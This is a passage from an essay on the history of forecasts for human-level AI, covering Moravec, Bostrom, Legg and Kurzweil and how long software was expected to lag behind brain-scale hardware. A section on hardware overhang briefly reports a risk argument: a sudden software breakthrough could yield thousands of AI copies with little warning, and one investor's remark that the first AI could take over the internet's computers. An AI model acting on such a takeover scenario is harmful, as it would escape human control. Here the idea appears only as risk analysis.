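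AI also made some progress while computers stayed at about 1 MIPS. In the 1976 essay, Moravec praised Mathlab, an MIT system that did algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people experienced in those subjects. MIT had developed it over ten years in which, by his account, researchers' computing power hardly changed. Still, his view is consistent with researchers succeeding at algebra while computer vision, which needs far more computation, stayed poor.

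Chess serves as a rough control group because it escaped the stall. Computer companies valued the publicity and lent chess programmers their fastest machines. Chess programs played dreadfully in the 1950s and reached the level of the world champion in 1997. Moravec credited some of this improvement to a handful of good ideas and a store of analysed openings and endings, but most of it to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine. Chess suits this kind of search unusually well because a program can generate every legal move and score the resulting positions. Duch pointed out that even Go was much harder to handle this way.

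The economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progressed. If it was the typical researcher's, the field could speed up by dismissing most of its researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the best machine available to anyone in AI, Moravec had to show that nobody in the field had used a much faster one before 1990. Hanson thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer made of thousands of small processors.

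During a sabbatical in 1992, Moravec tried to fit his robot program onto a Connection Machine in half a dozen ways and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while his desktop workstation provided 20. He also estimated that giving all the field's computers to 1 per cent of its sites would put those sites about seven years ahead, but that the political reaction would probably destroy 90 per cent of the funding.

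Hanson objected that, by Moravec's logic, even a field with a tenth of the money would progress faster if 1 per cent of the researchers received all of it. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, for example if a few researchers received 100 trillion operations per second overnight. But he still thought that computing power determined the pace of progress under the conditions of the time.

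### A model with no lag

A few days later Moravec offered Hanson a simple model. In it, a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, and the workstation performs 100 MIPS in year 1. The price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. With 1,000 researchers, the total cost is $200 million a year. Their workstations become powerful enough in about year 20, and full AI arrives that same year.

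He then considered a smaller staff with the same total spending on computers. If half the researchers leave and the rest get computers twice as powerful, AI could arrive in year 19. With 125 researchers, it could arrive in year 17. Ten researchers, each with a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, would have enough computing power in year 14.

The earlier dates apply only if the smaller staff can still make all the necessary discoveries in time. Moravec did not believe that ten people could, because progress takes a lot of trial and error and some luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". The model therefore has one completion date for the hardware and another for the discoveries, and AI arrives on the later of the two. Moravec calculated the hardware date and assumed that 1,000 researchers would make the discoveries by then. If they needed thirty years, the same model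 would give a lag of ten years.

Hanson similarly objected that a complete model would have to state how many trials are needed, what each costs, and how the number of successful trials depends on researchers and computing power. He also pointed out that if extra workers never got in each other's way, the sensible plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people as soon as the hardware became cheap enough. The same problem applies to Turing's estimate of sixty programmers.

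Another commentator, David Villa, doubted that anybody had to wait for cheap computers. He argued that a $20 million machine that approached human intelligence would be worth building to prove the point, and that a slightly larger one might improve itself. Moravec thought the project would cost at least hundreds of millions and that no government saw enough reason to pay. He preferred to work "patiently towards AI around 2020" than to campaign for a crash programme that might achieve it a few years sooner. His choice of threshold thus depended on a judgement about funders, which a single rich and enthusiastic buyer could have proved wrong.

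### Learning in place of programming

Faster computers could shorten the software lag by taking over some of the programmers' work, and Moravec gave examples of this. In the late 1980s, on machines of about 10 MIPS, good programs for reading printed text used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best of them soon learned entirely from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of speech.

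Moravec thought biology supported the same conclusion. An insect's genes contain enough information to specify the connections of each of its roughly 100,000 neurons. A person has 100 billion neurons but only a few billion bits of genetic information, so most of the detail in a human brain must come from learning. If a machine can learn in a similar way, programmers have to write only the part that learns. Turing had hoped his child machine would work this way.

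Robots would have an advantage over children, because a manufacturer could train one and copy the result into all the others. Moravec suggested that the factory might use a supercomputer for this, 1,000 times as powerful as the computer in each robot. That would add little delay, because once a brain-scale computer reaches his price threshold of $1,000, the supercomputer would cost about $1 million, which a robot manufacturer could surely afford. He did not estimate how long the training would take.

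Cheaper chips do not by themselves make examples cheaper to collect. The makers of Sphinx II collected speech from thousands of volunteers, whom they attracted with pizza and ice cream. Hanson observed that many AI researchers had chosen problems they believed were limited by knowledge rather than computing speed. When Moravec replied that human intuition needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as fast hardware, Hanson asked whether gathering that knowledge would also keep pace with computers.

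Moravec did not quite claim that software would keep pace with hardware. He wrote that larger AI systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet done, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would soon pay for it. He was confident that the task was feasible because evolution had produced human intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", including all the failures. This limit is very loose, since running that many experiments at a million a second would take about 32,000 years. Engineers can choose experiments more intelligently than evolution does and copy some of its answers, but Moravec didn't estimate how many trials this would save.

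Moravec's argument about learning is his best explanation of why software might closely follow hardware, because faster computers could produce the software by learning. But a good enough learning method or enough experience to learn from could still arrive late.

### The generations of robots

Moravec planned to gain that experience by building robots in stages that roughly followed animal evolution. *The Universal Robot* gave each stage a decade.

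| Period | What the robots of that generation can do |
|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Move around, find objects and handle them under fixed programs |
| 2010–2020 | Learn from success and failure, like a small mammal |
| 2020–2030 | Simulate their actions before carrying them out, perhaps as cleverly as a monkey |
| 2030–2040 | Reason as well, which gives them most human abilities |

This plan requires more than computing power. Sales of the early robots have to create an industry large enough to develop the later ones. The third generation's simulators also have to contain everyday human knowledge about kitchens, taps and dangerous heights, which Moravec expected to take "a large community of patient researchers". The plan therefore includes time for software, although he never listed it separately.

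Moravec's next book, *Robot* (1999), kept a similar timetable. According to a summary, it predicted that machines would reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. In his exchange with Duch, he described four decades of robot development that would parallel 400 million years of vertebrate evolution. He believed that information technology was repeating the evolution of nervous systems about ten million times faster. At that speed, 400 million years of evolution would take forty years, which fits the 2040 date without reference to computer prices.

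According to Moravec's 2004 account, *Robot* predicted brain-scale hardware in a $1,000 personal computer by about 2030, so the book's implied lag is about ten years. The 1997 paper gives no such figure, but it hints at a delay. In it, Moravec wrote that machines would master even the skills people find most natural, such as movement and social interaction, "within another half century", or by about 2048.

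| Forecast | Price threshold | Hardware date | Arrival date | Implied software lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay of 1976–78 | $1 million | 1986–88 | 1986–88 | None |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | $1,000 | About 2030 | 2030–2038 | 0 to 8 years |
| Paper of 1997 | $1,000 | Before 2030 | By about 2048 | Up to about 20 years |
| Model for Hanson, 1998 | $100,000 a year | About year 20 | About year 20 | None |
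| *Robot*, 1999 | $1,000 | About 2030 | 2040 | About 10 years |

Hardware could account for some of the ten-year gap in *Robot*. A $1,000 desktop computer may still be too bulky or use too much power to go inside a robot. Human-level reasoning in a desktop machine could also come earlier than a robot that can cook and climb stairs, since Moravec always considered perception and movement harder. But it is hard to attribute the whole gap to hardware when his plan calls for decades of development. When he said AI kept pace with computers, he seems to have meant that each improvement in hardware would soon allow a better robot. He did not consistently mean that human-level AI would appear in the same year as brain-scale hardware.

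Moravec's first generation of robots was an early test of this claim. In 1991 he thought that a billion operations per second would be enough for a robot to navigate, locate objects and control its arms. By 1998 AI programs already had half that power and it was doubling yearly, so the hardware was due in about 1999. He expected the robots to arrive between 2000 and 2010 and do jobs such as cleaning bathrooms, weeding lawns and cooking gourmet meals. In 2004 he reported that a company called Seegrid was building vehicles that navigated by sight with about a billion operations per second, but these were a long way from being able to cook.

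By 2004 Moravec had also lowered his estimate of what a billion operations per second could match, from the brain of a reptile in 1991 to that of a guppy. If the first generation needed ten times more computing power, yearly doubling would have supplied it about three years later.

In his exchange with Duch, Moravec had predicted robots with the competence of a lizard by 2010. *Rise of the Robots* (1999) predicted mobile robots as big as people by the same year, and the 2009 version of the article kept that date. He attributed the delay to the still-missing "computer-based artificial brain" rather than to the robots' bodies, since adequate mechanical arms already existed.

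## Allowances of ten or twenty years, 1988 to 2015

Moravec expected software to keep pace with hardware, but other forecasters allowed extra time for the software. Some specified ten or twenty years, and others gave only an arrival date.

The computer scientist David Waltz allowed perhaps twenty years after his hardware date of 2017, but AI Impacts reports no reason for the allowance. His essay appeared in the Winter 1988 issue of the journal *Daedalus*, whose other contributors disagreed about what kind of software AI needed and whether it needed any. In *Real Brains and Artificial Intelligence*, Reeke and Edelman (1988) wanted to abandon the distinction between hardware and software. They believed AI would come from machines that adapt to their surroundings without programs, by strengthening whichever of their many varied circuits work. Their simulated automaton, Darwin III, had learned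 this way to follow a moving object with its eye. If they were right, researchers would spend Waltz's twenty years designing a different kind of machine.

In the same issue Daniel Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, discussed the hope that a large enough network would simply begin to think. The idea appealed to people because they would not have to understand intelligence first, and he thought that understanding was probably a long way off. But he warned that the idea gave no guidance on how to build the network.

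According to AI Impacts, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that human-level AI was less than thirty years away, largely by extrapolating hardware. That would put its arrival before 2023, but he gave a single figure for the whole period, so we can't tell how much of it he allowed for software.

### Fifteen years of neuroscience

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated separate dates for the hardware and the software. He set out a case for expecting superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, in the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. He expected it to follow soon after human-level AI.

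He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as his low estimate for the brain. For the high estimate, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and gave the answer as 10¹⁷. (The exact product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, fits his dates better.) The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. He assumed that supercomputer speeds would double every 12 to 18 months, and so expected them to reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024.

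These dates are for the world's best machine. The US government had just ordered a $94 million computer twice as fast as the 1997 record holder. Bostrom thought AI researchers might need up to ten more years to get access to brain-scale hardware, depending on their funding. Some of the gap between his hardware date and his arrival date is therefore due to limited funding.

He expected the software to come from studying the brain. Projects such as CYC, whose staff had been typing in facts and rules for over a decade, seemed to him unlikely to convince a sceptic. He preferred a network that learns as a child does. It would need a supply of sensory information, which cameras and microphones could already provide, as well as the right learning rules and a suitable initial structure. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules and that researchers were not far from knowing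 them. He doubted that backpropagation, the usual way to train artificial networks, would work for large ones. (Developers still use it to train the largest models of the 2020s.)

The initial structure was harder. If every human ability depended on its own intricate inherited circuit, engineers would have an enormous amount to copy. Bostrom argued that the cortex is too flexible to work that way. Experimenters had redirected visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, and it had become sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. He concluded that most of the brain's detailed organisation comes from learning, so engineers might need rather little information from neuroscience.

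His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would have this information in about fifteen years, by 2012. He defended it by pointing out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier. This software date does not depend on computer prices. Supercomputers would be fast enough four to eight years before the neuroscience was ready if the low brain estimate is right, or three to twelve years after it if the high estimate is right.

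The low estimate also requires the very efficient programs that Moravec assumed. Bostrom admitted that programmers might learn how to write them only after simulating a whole brain neuron by neuron. In that case, getting the hardware for the low estimate earlier would not help them.

He later added four postscripts. In October 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so hardware had passed his low estimate on schedule, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In March 2008 he explained that he had meant only to outline a case, and he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half. That implies a median lag of more than 28 years from 2005, whereas his original guess for the neuroscience was only seven years from 2005.

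Bostrom had defended a looser claim before he wrote either of these postscripts. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a reply to critics, he asked readers to give "substantial probability" to machines outsmarting people within 50 years. That claim is much harder to refute than a forecast that adds a fixed allowance to a hardware date.

### Legg's missing algorithms

Shane Legg, then a researcher at University College London, went further than Bostrom and treated hardware as a nearly solved problem. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years and expected it to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020. A desktop computer with two good graphics cards already performed about 10¹³ FLOP/s. He concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right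 algorithms. Faster computers would still help them search and let them succeed with less efficient algorithms.

Legg expected neuroscience to explain how the brain does reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. The brain seemed to use a form of temporal difference learning, in which a learner corrects its forecast of future reward whenever a later forecast differs. The evidence still supported three versions, and he thought the matter would become clearer in a year or so. When he asked leading experts whether they would understand the system within ten years, they told him they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked.

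The cortex was a much harder problem. He doubted that neuroscientists studying it would help AI much for at least five years. Better wiring diagrams would not explain much on their own, and experimenters had only limited ways to watch the cortex in action. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce a substitute, a model that learns to represent the world at several levels of abstraction and to follow how it changes over time. He named deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, as one of several approaches that could lead to it.

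On this plan, the main parts would be ready by about 2020. His most likely year for roughly human-level AI was 2025. His mean was later, 2028, because he gave the 2030s a fair probability, and his 90% range was 2018 to 2036.

A talk Legg gave two months earlier suggests what he thought would happen in the remaining years. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that he expected desktop computers to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the early 2020s. Many groups would use them to develop brain-like designs, and groups with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster. He mentioned MC-AIXI, a program that had already learned noughts and crosses, simple mazes and Pac-Man without being given a strategy for any of them. MC-AIXI was far from human-level AI, and Legg did not say how long each stage would take.

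His software lag depends on which year counts as the hardware date, since the post doesn't estimate the brain's computation. If brain-scale hardware requires the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s he expected by 2020, the lag is 5 years to his most likely date and 8 years to his mean. If the hardware was already good enough in 2009, the lag is 16 to 19 years. Both readings are reasonable, because Sandberg and Bostrom had given 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for simulating a network of spiking neurons, and the fastest computers of 2009 already exceeded the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith later judged more likely than not to be enough.

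Legg's forecast implies a software lag of five years or nineteen, depending on how the lag is counted. The shorter count makes the software sound nearly finished. The longer one is a better measure of the work he had in mind, because he expected researchers to spend the whole decade before 2020 on the missing algorithms.

### Shulman's objection to the range

Carl Shulman, who worked at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, questioned the range in the comments on Legg's post. He thought other people with similar ability and knowledge would not give similar dates, and that Legg needed a good explanation for their disagreement before he could put 90% on an 18-year window. This objection applies even if Legg's date was a sensible central guess, because his range left only a one in ten chance for everything outside it, including the possibility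 that the cortex would take thirty years to replace.

Legg replied that few people followed theoretical neuroscience, were interested in designing general AI and also thought about the exponential growth of computing. The very few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted the sample was quite likely biased. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. He added that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, which Legg thought was unlikely to help. When Shulman asked how much he knew about that field, Legg said not a lot.

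This doesn't answer the objection, because people who study how to build general AI and think about exponential trends probably expect it sooner than other experts do. Their agreement is therefore weak support for a narrow range. AI Impacts reports that in 2012 Legg still agreed with his forecast.

### Close behind, or an even chance

The same list includes a 2012 forecast by Marcus Hutter, whose mathematical theory of an ideal learner is the basis for MC-AIXI. Hutter expected human-level AI not much later than the 2030s. He extrapolated hardware and believed that software would not lag far behind, which suggests a few years but gives no number to check. (He and Legg are both among the researchers at Google DeepMind who wrote *From AGI to ASI*.)

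Richard Sutton, co-author of a reinforcement learning textbook that Legg recommended, gave an even chance that the software would follow within a decade of sufficient hardware. If the chance is the same every year, it is about 7% a year, the average wait is about 14 years, and there is a one in four chance of waiting more than twenty. A lag of twenty years would therefore not be especially surprising under either Sutton's forecast or Waltz's, although Sutton's sounds much more optimistic.

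| Forecast | Hardware date | Arrival date | Software lag | Reason for the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz, 1988 | 2017 | About 2037 | 20 years | AI Impacts reports none |
| Vinge, 1993 | AI Impacts reports none | Before 2023 | Unknown | Relies mainly on hardware growth |
| Bostrom, 1997 | 2004–2024, for the fastest supercomputer | By 2033, for superintelligence | At most 9 to 29 years | Neuroscience needs about 15 years from 1997, and AI laboratories may wait up to 10 years for the hardware |
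| Legg, 2009 | 2009 or 2020 | 2025 (most likely), 2028 (mean) | 16–19 or 5–8 years | Researchers must find algorithms for reward learning and a substitute for the cortex |
| Hutter, 2012 | AI Impacts reports none | Not much later than the 2030s | Short, without a figure | Software follows closely behind hardware |
| Sutton, 2015 | About 2030 (implied) | Even chance by 2040 | Even chance of 10 years or less | AI Impacts reports none |

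### Where the round numbers came from

Legg comes closest to a plan, naming the missing parts and the field that would supply each one. But he had already been predicting 2025 for ten years when he wrote the post, and he says that in 2009 he encountered far more neuroscience than ever before. The date therefore can't have come from the plan, though the plan may have given him reasons to keep it.

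Bostrom reasoned that because computational neuroscience had grown from almost nothing in fifteen years, another fifteen might be enough to finish the part he needed. That growth shows that the field was moving quickly, but not how far it still had to go. AI Impacts' short summaries of the forecasts by Waltz, Hutter and Sutton give no calculation for the software, so the three allowances seem to be matters of judgement.

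Two summaries of the same argument allow different lengths of time for the software, which suggests that the exact number mattered little. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attributed to Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge the view that software would probably follow cheap brain-scale hardware within two decades, giving human-level AI before 2060. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, described the talk he and Shulman had just given on the subject, but he put cheap hardware at around 2040 and allowed thirty years for the software, which moved the date for human-level AI to 2070. Neither summary fits Solomonoff well, since he counted from a theory of intelligence rather than from cheap hardware.

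A forecaster can also choose a number without considering hardware. According to AI Impacts, Fallenstein and Mennen suggested a statistical rule in 2013 based on how long the field had existed. AI research was then about 60 years old, so the rule gave a median of about 60 more years until a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent. That is several times the usual allowance, but the rule uses no knowledge of the software, so it is hard to say that its estimate is better founded than the usual one.

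### Predicting hard work and predicting ideas

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 forecasts that gave a date for human-level AI. They called one common type "Moore's law hence AI", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular rate. Forecasters who argue this way pick some property of the brain, such as its operations per second, and predict AI for the year when computers match it.

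Armstrong and Sotala objected that this treats AI as a matter of "grind", meaning hard work and money. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video games often miss their announced release dates but are seldom extremely late, even though making them takes a lot of creativity. Insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom guess when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from the nineteenth century, even though they know exactly what they have to prove. AI researchers may not even know which insights they lack. A forecast from hardware therefore works only if the forecaster has shown that AI needs no new insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that this step was often missing.

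Armstrong and Sotala cited Bostrom's paper as an example, which seems a little harsh. Bostrom spent a whole section on software and argued that the brain's learning rules were few and its inherited structure fairly simple. If that is right, finding the rules could be closer to grind than to insight. But he did not show that neuroscientists could find them by steady work, as he conceded with his "wild guess". Armstrong and Sotala were kinder to Waltz, listing him among the minority who split the problem into parts, built a model or made interim predictions that others could check. Splitting the problem makes the hardware half easier to check, but the twenty-year allowance for software remains as uncertain as before.

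They also measured how far ahead each forecaster had placed human-level AI. Of 62 expert forecasts, 21 put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts. Legg's forecasts of 2025 and 2028 and Sutton's of 2040 fall within this range, while Waltz's 2037 was 49 years away when he wrote. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer dates at that distance. The similarity between expert and non-expert forecasts worried them more, because it suggests that expertise made little difference.

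The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, which excludes most long-range forecasts. Armstrong had also reduced every forecast to a single year, taking the middle of a range and making judgement calls about phrases such as "within thirty years". This could blur the pattern, but it would hardly explain gaps of fifty years between experts.

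People learn to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Forecasters of human-level AI have neither advantage, so there is good reason to expect poor results from experts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) concluded that explicit models generally predict better than experts' unaided judgement. The forecasts in the table use a model for the hardware and judgement for the software. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, avoided the problem by not assuming that hardware trends determine progress in software.

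### Trading software for hardware

Forecasters who add a lag to a hardware date assume that human-level AI needs a certain amount of hardware and a certain quality of software, and arrives when both are ready. Grace objected in 2015 that each can make up for a shortfall in the other.

Her example comes from the board game Go. The programs she compared choose a move by simulating many games and seeing which moves tend to win. MoGo, a strong program, needed enough hardware for 64 simulations to reach a given playing strength, while FatMan, a weaker program, needed enough for 1,024. That is 16 times as many, or four doublings, which would take six years if computing power doubles every 18 months. The real difference in hardware is probably smaller, because FatMan's simulations each seem to need less computing than MoGo's.

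If general intelligence is like Go in this respect, many combinations of hardware and software would reach human level. The human brain, with its evolved software, is one of them. Engineers will need less hardware than a brain if their software is better than the brain's, and more if it is worse. Their chess software turned out to be much better. Grace pointed out that the brain did not evolve to play chess, but that it may not have evolved to do AI research either. Machines might therefore take over that work before brain-scale hardware is available.

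The date when brain-scale hardware becomes affordable would still be a good guide to the date of human-level AI if even a large improvement in software saved only a little hardware. Suppose human-level AI would need twice a brain's worth of hardware with clumsy software and half a brain's worth with brilliant software. If affordable computing power doubles every 18 months, human-level AI would become affordable within 18 months of brain-scale hardware, before or after. If the requirement could instead be anywhere from a thousandth of a brain's worth to a thousand times a brain's worth, human-level AI could come up to 15 years earlier or later than brain-scale hardware. Bostrom's low and high brain estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because the low one assumes much more efficient software.

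Grace knew of no strong evidence about the size of the effect for general intelligence, and had found data on its size only for parts of chess and Go. She concluded that human-level AI was only moderately more likely around the date when brain-scale hardware becomes affordable than at other times. A forecaster who has no idea whether engineers will do better or worse than evolution could still use that date as a median, but with a wide range on both sides.

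The trade-off also makes a long fixed allowance harder to defend. Twenty years after the hardware date, at 18 months per doubling, the same money buys about 10,000 times as much computing, so programmers could succeed with software far less efficient than the brain's. The lag would last that long only if the missing software were something that extra computing can't replace, such as the new ideas McCarthy was waiting for.

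### What happens after a long lag

Sandberg and Shulman thought software might well depend on ideas of this kind. They found that faster hardware had improved AI in areas such as chess and computer vision, but that better software often brought larger gains. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Moravec could have replied that the computing power available to a typical AI program had hardly grown for much of that period.

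They suspected that research has to proceed partly in sequence. Researchers need the results of one experiment to design the next, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't do what 1,000 people do in ten. Money and faster computers would then shorten the lag only a little, and hardware would keep improving in the meantime.

The result is a hardware overhang. By the time somebody develops the software, as AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) points out, there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems. The number of copies follows from the lag. If one copy needs a brain's worth of computing and the price halves every d years, then after a lag of L years the price threshold buys:

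copies = 2^(L/d)

With a halving time of 18 months, a ten-year lag gives about 100 copies and a twenty-year lag about 10,000. With a slower halving time of 2.6 years, the same lags give about 14 and 200. The owner could also use the extra computing power to run fewer copies faster, or to run a larger system.

Sandberg and Shulman concluded that AI should change the world more gradually if it arrives early than if it arrives late. If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level system will use nearly all the computing its makers can afford, and they will have to wait for more hardware before they can run many others. If software is the last obstacle, a single discovery could give them thousands of systems almost at once. Society would then have little warning, and developers would have little time to make the systems safe. The investor Jaan Tallinn made the same point in a passage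 quoted in *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), adding that the first AI would have a whole internet of computers to take over.

Sandberg thought it would be hard to make a coherent case for AI that arrives late but changes things gradually. Grace's trade-off suggests one. If programmers improve their software little by little, the first human-level system could be so inefficient that it needs all the computing power they can buy, even twenty years after the hardware date. They would then have no spare hardware to run thousands of copies, although later efficiency gains could free some. A long lag leads to a large overhang only if the software becomes efficient quite suddenly.

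An overhang can also occur without a long lag. Training a model takes so much more computation than running it that the machines a laboratory used for training can usually run many copies afterwards. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that soon after the first AI system can do the work of AI researchers, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

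## Kurzweil's nine years for software, 1999 to 2024

Ray Kurzweil, who invented early machines for reading print aloud and recognising speech, allowed nine years for the software. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in about 2020 and a computer to pass the Turing test, in a stricter form than Turing's imitation game, by 2029. He has kept to 2029 for 25 years. He also explained the nine years more fully than most forecasters explained their own allowances, saying that neuroscientists would work out how the brain thinks and engineers would copy its methods.

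### The dates in the three books

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He thought $1,000 would buy that much computing by about 2020 and that machines would pass the Turing test by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he halved the brain estimate to 10¹⁶ but kept both dates. If computing per dollar doubles every year, as he believed, halving the estimate moves the hardware date forward by only a year. He also predicted that the singularity, by which he meant "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", would come in 2045.

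Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ is for reproducing what each region of the brain does. He also gave a figure of 10¹⁹ for modelling every neuron's behaviour in detail. If engineers need the detailed model, then with yearly doubling the hardware arrives ten years later, in 2030, and the software lag disappears. His hardware date of 2020 therefore assumes that neuroscientists will find the simplifications that make 10¹⁶ enough.

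In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both 2029 and 2045 but treated 10¹⁶ as an upper limit and 10¹⁴ as more likely. Under the price trend he assumed in 2005, the lower figure would have put the hardware date at about 2013. The lag to 2029 would then be sixteen years instead of nine, with no change in the software.

He was less consistent about how much computing $1,000 would buy after 2020. *How Neuronanotechnology Will Lead to Melding of Mind and Machine* (Kurzweil, 2007) gives a figure for 2029 that is a hundred times the book's main figure for the early 2030s. *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Kurzweil, 2008), published in Scientific American, uses the 1999 brain estimate again.

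| Source | Around 2020 | Around 2030 | When $1,000 matches all human brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Singularity Is Near*, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷, or 10²⁰ with specialised chips and spare computers on the internet | Mid-2040s |
| Talk of 2007 | No figure | 10¹⁹ | No figure |
| *Scientific American*, 2008 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2055 |

Unlike the book's figures, the 2008 figures fit a steady doubling every year. In the book, going from 10¹⁶ in 2020 to 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s takes only 3.3 doublings in about twelve years. Reaching 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s then takes 30 more, or one every five months. Kurzweil expected the doubling time to shorten, but hardly by that much. The Turing test date stayed at 2029 throughout, so it can't depend much on these figures.

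### What programmers could do in nine years

In 2000 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected that software was not improving as hardware was. Computers had become much faster, but programmers had not become much better at writing for them, and large programs were still brittle. If that continued, there would be no software worth running on brain-scale hardware when it arrived.

In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replied that Lanier was romanticising old software, and gave speech recognition, his own field, as an example. In 1985, a $5,000 program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech. By the time of his reply, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could follow continuous speech. The later program also ran on a much faster computer, so the comparison doesn't show how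 much of the improvement came from better programming.

Kurzweil's other example is closer to what Lanier was asking about. He wrote that three or four of his programmers could now do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year for 25 years earlier. That is roughly a twelvefold gain. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar bought doubled about every year.

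By Kurzweil's estimate, programmers would become 2^(9/6), or about 2.8, times as productive in the nine years from 2020 to 2029. Hardware would improve 2⁹, or 512, times over the same period. Programmer productivity would take 54 years to improve that much.

A team whose productivity doubles every six years does as much work in nine years as it would have done in about 16 at its original pace. If its productivity doubled every year, it would do more than 700 years' worth. At the six-year rate, programmers could finish by 2029 only if the work left in 2020 would have taken no more than about 16 years at the 2020 pace. Lanier could accept Kurzweil's figures and still doubt the forecast if he thought more work than that remained.

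Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", but said there was a specific plan for the rest: to learn the methods from the human brain rather than have programmers write the mind by hand. He also expected the programs to organise themselves, as neural networks do, so they would not have to become more brittle as they became more complex.

### How copying the brain was supposed to work

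Kurzweil based his forecast for the software on brain scanning. He believed that scanner resolution was doubling every year and that databases of brain scans were growing at about the same rate. He expected researchers to use the data to build mathematical models of each brain region and test them against living brains. In the 2005 book he wrote that such models "lag only slightly behind" the data. Engineers would then combine the methods found in several hundred regions into one system.

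On this account, software follows hardware because high-resolution imaging takes a great deal of computing, so faster computers lead to better scans, which lead to better models. Moravec had also expected faster computers to help produce the software, but by making experiments and learning cheaper.

The book's best-developed example is a simulation of the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement and contains more than half of its neurons. Javier Medina, Michael Mauk and their colleagues at the University of Texas simulated more than 10,000 of these neurons and 300,000 connections. They tested the simulation on a standard learning task in which a puff of air hits the eyelid whenever a tone sounds. After 100 to 200 repetitions, a person blinks at the tone alone, but unlearns the habit if the tone then sounds many times without the puff. After the team adjusted various parameters,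 the simulation behaved roughly the same way. When they removed parts of it, the results resembled those from rabbits with damage to the cerebellum.

Kurzweil thought this simulation would not be difficult to enlarge, because the cerebellum repeats the same basic wiring billions of times. If the cerebellum has about 5 × 10¹⁰ neurons, a full-size simulation would be five million times larger, or about 22 doublings. At one doubling a year from 2005, researchers would reach full size in about 2027, which fits his forecast well. But this calculation covers only size. A full-size cerebellum would coordinate movement and learn when to blink, and engineers would still have to work out how people reason.

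His other main example, Lloyd Watts's software model of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing, had already improved a working product. As the first stage of a speech recogniser, it could pick out one speaker against background noise, which Kurzweil said no automatic system had managed before.

Kurzweil also cited the Human Genome Project. At the speed of the 1980s, sequencing the genome would have taken thousands of years, but the speed doubled every year and the project finished in 2003. He expected brain mapping to speed up in the same way. In the *Scientific American* article he suggested slicing and scanning a frozen brain, using better versions of existing scanners, or sending microscopic robots through the bloodstream. He thought such robots were at least two decades away, which meant about 2028 at the earliest, a year before he expected people to have largely mastered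 the software. He did not think the plan depended on the robots, because the brain's structure is so repetitive that researchers would not need to see every connection.

### A growth rate without a starting point

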